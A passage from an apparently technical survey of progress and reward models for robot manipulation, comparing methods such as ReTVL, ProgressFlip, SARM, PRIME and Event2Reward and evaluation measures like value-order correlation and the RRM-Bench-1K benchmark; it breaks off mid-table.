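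−w log σ((V⁺ − V⁻)/0.1)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a scale of 0.1 and a weight w. When w is 1, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the better moment scores 0.1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 0.1 lower. The weight is exp(−d/6), where d is the number of frames between the better moment and the mark. It falls from 0.72 at two frames to 0.14 at twelve, because a frame farther from the mark is less certain to belong to the mistake or its repair.

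Outside these windows, the model trains on ordinary time labels, and the last frames of failed attempts get a label of 0. The time labels set the score's overall scale, and the comparisons determine how it changes around mistakes.

This shape agrees with the optimal value in the earlier example of a jammed peg, where value fell as the peg jammed and rose as the robot pulled it out. It fits less well when the demonstrator notices a mistake late. For example, the gripper might close beside the peg and travel empty for five seconds before the operator turns back. The first half of that movement lies outside the windows, so its time labels keep rising and the model learns to reward superficial progress.

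### What the corrections changed

Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on four tasks with a real robot arm: putting a spoon on a plate, stacking three blocks, folding a towel, and putting an object in a drawer. For each task, 30 annotated trajectories were enough for training, and the team tested it on 20 others. The table compares ReTVL with three other scores. TOPReward uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete. Robometer is a general-purpose reward model trained on rewound videos and comparisons between trajectories. The third is the team's version of RECAP's value function, which predicts how many steps remain until success.

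| Score | Value-order correlation | Separating corrections from other stretches | Before the correction above its start | After the correction above its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.264 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP value | 0.985 | 0.372 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.797 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the order of those frames. The team calculated it only on clean successes. The next column measures whether the largest drops in the score cluster around corrections, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the share of corrections at which the score at the marked moment is lower than the average score over the one second before it and the one second after it, respectively.

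A score that always rose would have a VOC of 1, and its last two entries would be 0 and 1. Robometer comes close to this pattern. Its VOC of 0.994 is the highest in the table, and it ranks the state before the correction above the state at the start of the correction in only 0.086 of cases. Its training on rewound videos did not prepare it for these mistakes. High values in the last column are weak evidence that a model recognises recovery, since any rising score produces them.

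ReTVL and the RECAP value both start from Robometer's trained network, so comparing them (0.740 against 0.296) gives the best idea of what the marked corrections contribute.

The team also tried drawing a dip into the time labels around each correction and training the model to predict them. This needed the same annotations, and VOC was as high as Robometer's, but the score before the correction exceeded the score at its start in only 48.6% of cases. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model fitted the pattern of numbers without learning what a mistake looks like. Drawing a dip also requires choosing how far the score should fall, which nobody knows, whereas comparisons specify only which moment is better.

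They then used the scores to weight pieces of a larger, mixed set of demonstrations for imitation. A piece got a weight of about 0.5 if the score rose by an average amount over it, near 0 if the score rose much less or fell, and 1 if the rise was among the largest. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task.

| Task | Plain imitation | RECAP value | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
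| Blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Plain imitation is an easy baseline to beat because it copies failed trajectories at full weight. The RECAP policy is a better comparison because it used the same demonstrations and weighting rule as the ReTVL policy. Over all 80 trials, the RECAP policy succeeded 50 times and the ReTVL policy 64 times. That difference is convincing, but each single task had too few trials to conclude much from.

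Actions that annotators had marked as bad got an average weight of 0.54 with the RECAP value and 0.11 with ReTVL. For recovery actions, the weight rose from 0.44 with RECAP to 0.64 with ReTVL. ReTVL therefore gave little weight to mistakes without discarding everything near them, so the policy could still learn how to recover.

### Learning from human takeovers

When a person supervising a robot takes control as it starts to fail, the control system can record the moment automatically. In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use automatically written scripts to divide each task into stages. If a takeover happens during a stage, they label the part before the takeover as failure and the part after it as recovery.

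Like TimeRewarder, their model predicts the signed distance in time between two frames, but it divides that distance by a fixed maximum, usually 64 steps, instead of the length of the recording. Two frames 32 steps apart in an expert demonstration therefore get a label of 0.5, or −0.5 in reverse order. Recovery frames get labels the same way.

Giving failures exact negative labels too would put contradictory labels on nearly identical inputs, because a failing robot doesn't undo its work at the speed at which an expert does it. Suppose that an arm hovers over a lemon slice without grasping it. Frames 32 steps apart would get −0.5 and frames 8 steps apart −0.125, although all the frames look the same and progress hasn't changed.

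Gu and colleagues use a one-sided loss for failures instead. If the model's prediction is Δ, the loss is

max(0, Δ + 0.1)

A prediction of 0.3 has a loss of 0.4, a prediction of 0 has a loss of 0.1, and any prediction of −0.1 or less has no loss. This trains the model to predict that the robot isn't advancing, but not how fast it is moving backwards in the task. The loss is slightly wrong for a pure stall, because it penalises the correct prediction of 0. It can also penalise correct predictions of progress, because the failure segment starts at the beginning of the stage and may include a good approach to the object.

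After training, the model scores a moment by comparing it with the frame 32 steps later, or with the frame where a person takes over if that comes first. Without the takeover limit, the robot would get credit for the person's repair. In failures during a drink-mixing task, removing this limit raised the average score from −0.16 to +0.15.

The benefit of the one-sided loss varied between tasks. Replacing it with exact negative labels lowered the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.918 to 0.601 on table clearing, but only from 0.813 to 0.779 on drink mixing. The argument against exact labels is sound, but how much harm they do seems to depend on how the robot fails.

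The next table compares ProgressFlip with three other scores. TimeRewarder and STEAM train on reversed pairs of frames, while SARM uses stage labels. The first three columns come from real robots, and policy success is an average over four simulated tasks and two real ones. The evaluation also included moments farther from a takeover, so ProgressFlip's AUROC is lower here than in the comparison of losses.

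| Score | VOC | AUROC for failures | Failures with a marked drop | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRewarder | 0.998 | 0.492 | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| SARM | 0.997 | 0.564 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| STEAM | 0.996 | 0.554 | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| ProgressFlip | 0.999 | 0.698 | 85.4% | 70.8% |

All four models put frames in nearly perfect order, but TimeRewarder and STEAM were at or only slightly above chance at separating failures from other moments. This supports the objection to reversed videos more directly than the Robometer result does, because here the researchers trained the models on the tasks in question. However, ProgressFlip had an advantage because the test defined failures by takeovers, which also provided its training labels. An AUROC of 0.698 also leaves many errors.

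The policy results depend heavily on how the team used the scores. Their rule multiplies a frame's weight by exp(Δ) and by a factor that is larger for stages where the robot often fails. On the two real tasks, imitating demonstrations and interventions with equal weights succeeded in 38.3 per cent of trials. Weighting by ProgressFlip's score alone raised this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the factor for difficult stages raised it to 83.3 per cent. The small effect of the score alone makes sense, since a frame with a score of 0.5 gets less than twice the weight of one with a score of −0.1. But the score does matter when combined with the other factor, because replacing it with STEAM's reduced success from 83.3 to 61.7 per cent.

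On a simulated pouring task, ProgressFlip and STEAM both reached 52 per cent. Gu and colleagues explain that nobody can undo a spill, so operators took over before the liquid left the bottle, and the recordings contained few clear examples of spills.

### Behaviour that people reject

A robot can finish a task in a way nobody would accept, and there may be no correction or takeover to show when it went wrong. In the position paper *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models on videos from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine, which is a vision-language model trained to predict progress.

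The team added up each model's scores over an attempt and checked whether the totals ranked pairs of attempts as the human evaluators did. Guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with people in 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and in 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Part of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores, which can favour long attempts.

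Example videos show the problem. In one, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models gave it high scores. In another, a robot poured some nuts outside a plate while the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. The team also describes shortcuts that make a task look complete but that people reject.

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of failure data on GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Video frames of real failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes are easy to see.

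Results on tool use and pouring improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples included a score for every moment of the failed attempt. RoboArena has no such scores, so the team used GVL to generate ten sets and kept one whose total agreed with the human preference. In one case, the prompted model gave a much lower score when a robot dropped a wiper, a drop it had previously missed.

These results only partly support the paper's title. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, nobody retrained a reward model on failures, and nobody trained a policy on the improved scores. GVL also ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and newer models may need less help. Tian and colleagues argue that, with only successful examples, it is very hard to estimate how often a model will mistake a failure for a success. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the model could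 simply report when it is uncertain.

### Annotation cost and coverage

The remedies differ in how much work they need from people, and each of them leaves some setbacks uncovered.

| Remedy | Human work beyond successful demonstrations | Setbacks covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed video | none | orderly undoing of earlier steps | drops, spills, collisions |
| Repeated frames or slow playback | none | standing still | movement without effect |
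| Marked corrections | about 43 seconds per trajectory | brief mistakes that the demonstrator repairs | failed repairs, accidents beyond repair |
| Takeovers | an operator supervises the robot and intervenes | stalls, detours and losses caused by the robot's own policy | accidents that the operator prevents |
| Human scores and comments | an evaluator judges each attempt | collisions, poor quality, shortcuts | failures missing from the examples |

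Edited videos are a sensible starting point because they take little effort to make. The main objection to reversed videos is that a real drop looks nothing like a grasp played backwards. Repeating frames avoids this problem because a real pause looks much like a frozen video.

Marking corrections also takes little time. At 43 seconds each, the 120 training trajectories for ReTVL's four tasks took one annotator less than an hour and a half. But the demonstrations have to contain mistakes, so an engineer who has removed every clumsy recording has nothing to mark. Takeovers need no annotation afterwards, but they need a working robot, a policy good enough to get partway through the task, and a person's full attention. They make the most sense for a team that already collects them to improve its policy. They also show the robot's own mistakes, which may differ from those of a human demonstrator.

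Accidents that nobody can repair are the hardest to cover. Qin and colleagues exclude objects that fall out of reach, along with collisions and repairs that don't work, because the score shouldn't recover after them. Operators try to prevent such accidents, and reversing a video of a spill-free pour doesn't produce a spill. To cover them, an engineer needs recordings of failed attempts that a team would normally delete, accidents staged with cheap materials, or a simulator.

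## Replacing elapsed time with stages, events or distances

Reversed videos and marked corrections teach a model that its score can fall, but most training targets are still based on elapsed time. The same state therefore gets different labels in fast and slow recordings. To avoid this, engineers can give each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress scale, measure how far the robot still has to move, or compare moments before and after events such as dropping an object. These labels require annotators, overlapping demonstrations or recordings of mistakes.

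### Stages with fixed shares

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on a robot that folds T-shirts. Flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or many, depending on how it lies. The label t/T for a fully flattened shirt could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

SARM computes its labels as follows:

1. The engineer lists the stages. One version for shirts has five: grab the shirt, move it to the centre, flatten it, fold it and put it in the corner.
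2. Annotators watch each recording and mark where every stage starts and ends.
3. For each stage k, the method calculates the fraction of each recording that the stage takes up and averages these fractions over the dataset. The average, α(k), is the stage's share of the scale. Flattening gets 25 per cent and folding 55 per cent.
4. A frame in stage k gets the label P + α(k)τ, where P is the total share of the earlier stages and τ is the fraction of the current stage's duration that has passed.

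Suppose that, besides the 100-step peg recording, there is a 300-step one. The operator again grasps the peg at step 30, but then takes 120 steps to carry it and 150 to insert it. Grasping takes up 30 per cent of the first recording and 10 per cent of the second, so its average share is 20 per cent. The average shares for carrying and inserting are 45 and 35 per cent.

| Moment | Time label, 100 steps | Time label, 300 steps | Stage label in both |
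|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds the peg | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The peg is above the hole | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| The peg is in the hole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The stage labels agree at every boundary, but elapsed time still determines the values in between. In the 100-step recording, the arm pauses for the first 20 of the 50 steps in the carrying stage. The label rises by 0.45 × 20/50 = 0.18 during the pause, almost as much as the 0.20 it gains with time labels. SARM removes the assumption that all demonstrations run at the same pace, but keeps the assumption that later is better within each stage. Dividing the task into more stages limits the error, since a pause can't raise the label by more than its stage's share.

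An earlier method, REDS, makes a similar compromise. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) treat the number of the current stage as the true reward and train a network to match it. Because that number is constant within a stage, they add a loss that makes later frames of expert demonstrations score higher. On a real furniture-assembly task, 150 episodes of practice raised the average number of completed stages from 1.10 to 2.45. With a reward from a video-prediction model, the average rose only from 1.10 to 1.25. REDS had trouble with changes that are hard to see, such as a table leg turning as the robot screws it in.

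### SARM's results on shirts

SARM uses one network to identify the stage and another to estimate progress within it. Chen and colleagues trained them on annotated recordings, 500 with five stages and 200 with eight, holding back a tenth for testing. They then tested whether the scores could distinguish successes, partial successes and failures among 36 attempts by a real robot.

| Model | Squared error on demonstrations | Attempts sorted correctly |
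|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.064 | 11 of 36 |
| VLC, which learns from frame order | 0.083 | 12 of 36 |
| LIV, pre-trained on kitchen videos | 0.021 | 24 of 36 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 27 of 36 |
| SARM without rewound frames | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |

Comparing errors on demonstrations favours SARM because the correct answers are stage labels, and SARM was trained on labels of that kind. Sorting the robot's attempts is a fairer test because their outcomes don't depend on any labelling rule. Rewound frames made no useful difference on demonstrations but prevented five errors on the robot's attempts. The team had removed every recording that contained a mistake from the training data, so the stage labels alone gave the model no examples of a falling score.

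In one failed attempt, the robot almost finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave the final state a high score, while SARM's score reflected the shirt's condition.

The team next trained policies to imitate 200 hours of demonstrations, most of them without stage annotations. SARM gave more weight to actions followed by a larger rise in its score. The team tested each policy 12 times on each task.

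| Training data | Folding a flat shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward model, so comparing them gives the best estimate of how much SARM's design contributes. The two-minute filter did as well as ReWiND on flat shirts, which suggests that a team with no budget for annotation should try it first. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND classified 28, so stages seem to help less on shorter tasks.

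### Wrong, missing and reordered stages

If a model identifies the wrong stage, its score can still rise smoothly. For example, suppose the gripper closes beside the peg and the model predicts that the carrying stage has begun. As the empty gripper travels to the hole, the score climbs from 0.20 to 0.65, and the curve looks normal. An annotator who marks the end of the grasp too early puts the same error into the training data.

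Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured how much it matters to identify the current stage correctly. Their model gives each of K stages an equal share of the task and calculates progress as (k + p)/K, where k is the number of completed stages and p is the progress within the current one. They tested it on assembling a toy car in ten stages, a task it had not been trained on. The model identified the current stage correctly 69.5 per cent of the time, and its typical error was 1.38 stages. When GPT-6 identified the stage instead, with 86.6 per cent accuracy, and Grana estimated only the progress within it, the typical error fell to 0.49 stages.

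Grana reduces the damage from wrong stage choices by training on them. If it selects a stage later than the correct one, the target for progress within the selected stage is 0, and if it selects an earlier stage, the target is 1. The peg model in the example would then learn to stay at 0.20 while the empty gripper moves, if it recognises that the gripper is empty.

Some recordings lack a stage because the task didn't require it. SARM discards them, which would waste recordings of parcels that need no centring or flipping. Wang, Niu and colleagues instead give credit at the start for any stage whose requirements are already met. If four stages had equal shares, a parcel that needed neither centring nor flipping would start at a progress value of 0.5.

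They also lower the label during annotated errors, no faster than it was rising before. Under Grana's harsher rule, if a robot has finished six of nine stages and drops a screw halfway through the seventh, its progress falls from 6.5/9 to 6/9. Neither rule measures how much work the robot has lost. Grana's rule also assumes that the six finished stages remain complete, which would be false if the falling screw knocked off a part.

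A fixed order of stages penalises other valid orders. Xu and colleagues raised this problem with the four table legs, and stage labels can make it worse. Under Grana's rule, stages after the first unfinished one earn no credit, so a robot that starts with the third leg on the list gets no credit for it until it has attached the first two. Users can give Grana a different list without changing the network, but they have to know which order the robot will follow. For interchangeable parts, it is simpler to define stages by how many parts are attached, such as "two legs attached".

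Engineers can also replace the clock inside a stage with physical measurements. *STARE-VLA* (2025) uses the relation between the gripper and its target. *RoboStep* (2026) generates a small program for each task. In one simulated task, where a robot picks up a stick and pushes an object with it, progress in the lifting stage is

0.25 × grasped + 0.30 × held + 0.45 × lifted

The score stays at 0.55 while the gripper holds the stick without lifting it, however long the robot waits. The program reads the positions of the stick and gripper from the simulator, so a real robot would need another way to measure them.

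A method can use stages and still base its labels on elapsed time. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces SARM's task-specific stages with 21 actions that recur across tasks, so that one stage recogniser can serve many tasks. But it trains the score to predict −(T − t)/T, which is the time label minus 1. The labels therefore depend on the recording's length again, and the grasp at step 30 gets −0.70 in the 100-step recording and −0.90 in the 300-step one. The recognised action still helps the network, since removing it raised the error on demonstrations from 0.020 to 0.034.

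### Distance through a graph of demonstrations

PRIME, the method that Wang, Tang and colleagues developed for peg insertion, measures how far the robot still has to move. Annotators only have to identify the recordings that end in success, and don't have to mark stages or mistakes.

PRIME turns every time step in every demonstration into a node in a graph. It connects consecutive steps of the same demonstration. It also connects steps from different demonstrations if the gripper is in nearly the same position and the camera images look alike. The length of a connection is the distance the gripper moves, plus a small amount for movement of its fingertips. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds d(s), the length of the shortest path from each state s to a successful ending. Progress over a short sequence of actions is the reduction in d.

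The robot earns nothing for pausing, because d doesn't change while it is still. Detecting an overshoot is harder and requires more than one demonstration. Suppose that in recording A the peg moves 3 cm past the hole, comes back and goes 2 cm down into it. In recording B, the peg goes straight in.

| Moment in recording A | Distance left, using A alone | Distance left, with A and B connected |
|---|---|---|
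| Above the hole for the first time | 8 cm | 2 cm |
| 3 cm past the hole | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Back above the hole | 2 cm | 2 cm |

With recording A alone, the whole detour counts as progress because the only known route to success includes it. Connecting A to B provides a shortcut, so the robot loses 3 cm of progress on the way out and regains it on the way back.

The shortcuts have to be physically possible. To check this, the team had the robot move between the states that PRIME had linked in 20 new recordings, and more than 99.4 per cent of the moves worked. But the limits on position and appearance need tuning. On a difficult peg task, success ranged from 30 to 70 per cent depending on how close two positions had to be.

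The researchers used PRIME and several other scores to choose which actions a policy should imitate most often. The noisy demonstrations included repeated insertion attempts, while the expert ones contained only occasional errors. Each policy had 30 trials.

| Task and demonstrations | Plain imitation | Linear time | SARM | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, noisy | 86.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
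| Drawer, expert | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, noisy | 33.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Peg, expert | 86.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Difficult peg, noisy | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Difficult peg, expert | 66.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Charger, noisy | 10.0% | 0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Charger, expert | 46.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 66.7% |

Weighting by elapsed time did worse than plain imitation in every row, so a poor progress score can be worse than none. SARM helped with noisy data but reduced success on all three insertion tasks when the demonstrations came from experts. In a separate test that points to a likely cause, a professional data collector chose 120 pairs of moments that differed by small but important position errors. PRIME ranked 92.5 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for SARM and 70 per cent for linear time. Most of these differences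 arise within a stage, where SARM still relies on elapsed time.

PRIME's advantage was smaller in simulated reinforcement learning. Policies succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time with PRIME, 60.8 per cent with a time-based reward and 54.0 per cent with a success signal alone. Results varied by about 6 points across the three training runs, so PRIME's lead over the time-based reward is uncertain.

PRIME assumes that the distance the gripper moves is a good measure of the remaining work, instead of assuming that every action in a successful recording contributes to the task. Distance suits insertion, but turning a screw hardly moves the gripper's centre, and glue sets without any movement. Repeated motions are probably a problem too. If the scene before the second pick of a cube looks like the scene before the fifth, PRIME may connect them and skip three repetitions.

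### Relations between events

*Event2Reward* keeps time labels for successful recordings in which nothing goes wrong. For other recordings, annotators mark events, and the training loss compares the scores of frames during or after an event with the score of a reference frame:

- **Stall.** The score should stay within 0.02 of the reference.
- **Regression and recovery.** While the robot has lost something it had achieved, the score should be at least 0.1 below its values before the loss and after the recovery. The gap is smaller if those values are close to 0.
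- **No further progress.** For the rest of a failed attempt, the score should not exceed the reference.
- **Unrecovered regression.** After a loss that the robot never repairs, the score should be at least 0.1 below the reference.

The loss is the square of the amount by which a score breaks its rule. For example, a robot might drop a cup and later pick it up again, with a score of 0.60 both before the drop and after the recovery. Any score up to 0.50 in between has no loss, while a score of 0.55 is 0.05 too high and has a loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. Nobody has to decide how much progress the robot lost by dropping the cup, and the rules cover accidents that retry labels leave out.

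The team started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which 46,958 were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed events in one pass and refined them in another, while people annotated each recording without seeing the model's output. On one source of 8,146 recordings, the model's main event type matched the annotators' in 87.6 per cent of cases. Reviewers examined 1,370 disputed or incomplete cases and chose the human annotation in 1,079 and the model's in 230. Machine annotation alone would therefore have added a noticeable number of errors.

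An experiment on four simulated tasks separated the effect of the relations from that of the extra data. The policy's success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 19.6 per cent with time labels alone and 36.7 per cent with time labels and relations. It was 19.1 per cent with the same mixture of recordings but the relation loss switched off, and 19.4 per cent when comparisons between whole successful and failed trajectories replaced the relations. The improvement must therefore come from the relations.

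Using relations without time labels failed in a different way. The model's scores shrank almost to zero, with an average range of 0.002 within a recording, compared with 0.51 for the combined method. A constant score satisfies the rules for stalls and for no further progress, and a constant score near zero breaks the recovery rule only slightly. The time labels prevent this by giving the score a scale, but using them keeps the assumption that clean successes advance at a steady pace.

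The next table shows final success rates on 40 simulated robot tasks from LIBERO. Robo-Dopamine, one of the comparison methods, derives its labels from keyframes.

| Task group | Success signal only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

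On real robots, 30 minutes of training gave an average success rate of 60.0 per cent on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8 per cent for Robometer and 23.3 per cent for the success signal alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 per cent.

### When annotation is worth its cost

Time labels are a reasonable choice for short tasks that always take about the same time, since stages would put the boundaries in nearly the same places. Stages are worth using when the initial inspection of the dataset shows that matching views in different recordings have very different time labels.

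Cao and colleagues timed 12 annotators. Marking stage boundaries took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, and marking poor or failed actions as well took 1.5 minutes. Assigning numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes, and reviewers accepted fewer of those scores without revision. Boundaries alone are enough for clean successes, so marking poor or failed actions is worth the extra 0.4 minutes only for recordings with mistakes.

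The number of recordings to annotate depends on the model. The table gives the typical error, measured in stages, on two assembly tasks that take three to five minutes each.

| Model | Annotated recordings | Airplane, 9 stages | Car, 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 15 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| SARM | 100 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Grana | 15 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Grana | 100 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 with a list of stages | 0 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

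Marking the boundaries takes about four minutes per recording, so 15 recordings take a little over an hour and 100 take more than seven hours. Annotating 100 recordings instead of 15 cut SARM's error by a third on one task and by half on the other. Grana gained less from the extra annotation because it had already trained on 200 other tasks. GPT-6 needed no annotation and did about as well as SARM with 100 recordings, but scoring one recording cost about $38. On another assembly task with up to 18 stages, GPT-6's error was 1.81 stages, compared with 0.40 for SARM with 15 recordings.

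Event labels can take even less work. For each real task, *Event2Reward* adapted its model with five successful recordings and five flawed ones, and marking the events took about a minute in total. Leaving out training on the large annotated collection lowered final success only from 72.2 to 70.1 per cent in one group of simulated tasks. A team that already has a pre-trained progress model should therefore label a few of its own robot's mistakes before it pays for a large dataset.

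For precise insertion, PRIME is the better first choice because it detects differences too small for stage boundaries to capture. It used only 20 to 50 demonstrations per task. Processing 300,000 frames took about 49 minutes on one graphics card, almost all of it spent encoding the images.

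## Testing a progress score before a policy is trained on it

A progress score is worth testing on recordings before a policy is trained on it, especially recordings in which time passes but the task doesn't advance. Engineers usually plot a progress model's scores for a few demonstrations. These curves tend to rise smoothly whichever labels the model learned from, and a score that only measured elapsed time would produce much the same curves. A policy trained on the score will also soon reach states that the plots don't cover.

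### Value-order correlation

The most common test is VOC, the correlation between scores and frame order, which Ma and colleagues introduced together with GVL. They calculate it from ranks, on successful demonstrations. With n frames and no ties, Spearman's version is

VOC = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's position in the video and its position after sorting by score. VOC is 1 if every later frame scores higher, −1 if every later frame scores lower, and near 0 if the scores are unrelated to the order.

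VOC became popular because it is easy to calculate. The direct way to test a score is to train a policy on it, which takes a separate experiment for every task and often a robot that the researchers don't have. Earlier papers had relied on what Ma and colleagues call an "eye-test", in which researchers judged whether the curves for a few videos looked smooth. VOC replaces that judgment with a number and needs only the videos, so Ma and colleagues could calculate it for 1,000 recordings from 50 datasets.

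Other researchers soon adopted VOC, but they calculate it differently. *OpenGVL* (2025), a benchmark for choosing training data, uses Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation. Liang and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which compares elapsed time with the scores themselves, not only with their order. VOC figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

The fault in VOC is that a clock gets a perfect result without looking at the video. An accurate score can do worse, as in this invented ten-frame recording, in which the robot drops a peg at frame 5 and starts again:

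| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Clock | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Sorting the frames by task state gives Σd² = 44, so a score that matched the task state exactly would have a VOC of 1 − 264/990, or 0.73. The clock's VOC is 1. Pauses also lower an accurate score's VOC, but much less, to 0.995 in the 100-step peg recording.

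VOC also depends on the quality of the recording. Ma and colleagues use this to find poor demonstrations, since retries and repeated views should stop a good model's scores from rising steadily. A low VOC can therefore come from a bad model or a clumsy demonstration. A high VOC doesn't show that a model is accurate either, since the model may be following elapsed time. In ReTVL's results, for example, the model with the highest VOC was the worst at recognising mistakes.

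*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a check that plays the video backwards, which should reverse the scores too. This detects a model that counts frames, because its score would keep rising, but not one that has only learned what late frames look like. The paper combines the forward correlation a and the backward correlation b into one number, 2ab/(a + b), which is undefined for a pure frame counter because a = 1 and b = −1. It is better to report the two correlations separately.

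### How RRM-Bench-1K labels falls

To test whether a score falls when it should, researchers need recordings in which things go wrong, with labels that show when. Liang and colleagues published such a collection, RRM-Bench-1K, in November 2026. It consists of 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras filming each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures were not staged.

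The labels come from a three-step process:

1. For each task, the researchers list the parts that earn credit, such as each book that belongs on a shelf, and the rule for keeping that credit. A placement loses its credit if the robot undoes it. An action that only has to happen once keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
2. AI models propose events, such as completions, failed attempts and losses. Annotators check each one against the video and add those that the models missed.
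3. A program converts the list and the events into a score for every moment.

In one video, a robot puts books back on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over 19.6 seconds in. The label drops to 0 at that point, even though the robot had already placed the books. The label falls at least once in 122 of the attempts, more than half.

The benchmark compares labels one second apart and ignores intervals in which the label doesn't change. This leaves 17,381 intervals, and the label falls in 1,702 of them. Failed attempts account for 863 of these falls, and drops or failed releases for 704. Another 66 come from the robot losing something it had achieved, 54 from placing something in the wrong location, and 15 from actions that had no effect.

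The labelling program gives temporary credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. A model that raises its score only after a success would therefore miss many of those 863 falls, even though scoring this way is reasonable. The results for the 66 losses are tentative because the losses come from only seven attempts.

The benchmark also groups videos into four contrast suites. Each suite separates the task state from something that normally goes with it.

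| Suite | What the score has to distinguish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | a motion that works from one that doesn't | the gripper wipes the table without holding a cloth |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | a correct action from a similar but wrong one | the robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | a lasting result from one that the robot later loses | the shelf falls over after the robot has filled it |
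| Visibility | a camera view that shows the result from one that hides it | a wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised robot reward models, including Robometer, RoboReward and GVL. Seven were general-purpose vision-language models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one was Jev 1.14, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed answers. Liang and colleagues asked the general-purpose models to score all the frames of a video in order and, in a separate type of question, to compare two neighbouring frames.

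### F1 and Macro-F1

For each interval, the benchmark checks whether the evaluator's score moves in the same direction as the label. It then calculates precision and recall. For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the model predicts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. For falls, Robometer has a precision of 0.181 and a recall of 0.263, which gives an F1 of 0.214. About four in five of the falls it predicts are false alarms, and it misses nearly three quarters of the real ones.

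Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls, so it weights both equally even though nine in ten intervals are rises. Robometer's F1 is 0.893 for rises but much lower for falls, which brings its Macro-F1 down to 0.554. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a model that always predicted a rise would be right 90.2 per cent of the time, while the best evaluator reached only 86.5 per cent.

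A useful baseline for Macro-F1 is also the score from always answering "rising", which is 0.474 (the average of an F1 of about 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls). This is higher than the scores of 9 of the 18 specialised models that work with a single camera view.

### What the evaluators' scores follow

The table compares a clock with some of the evaluators. The two general-purpose models scored all the frames in order.

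| Evaluator | VOC | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0.474 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.154 | 0.429 |
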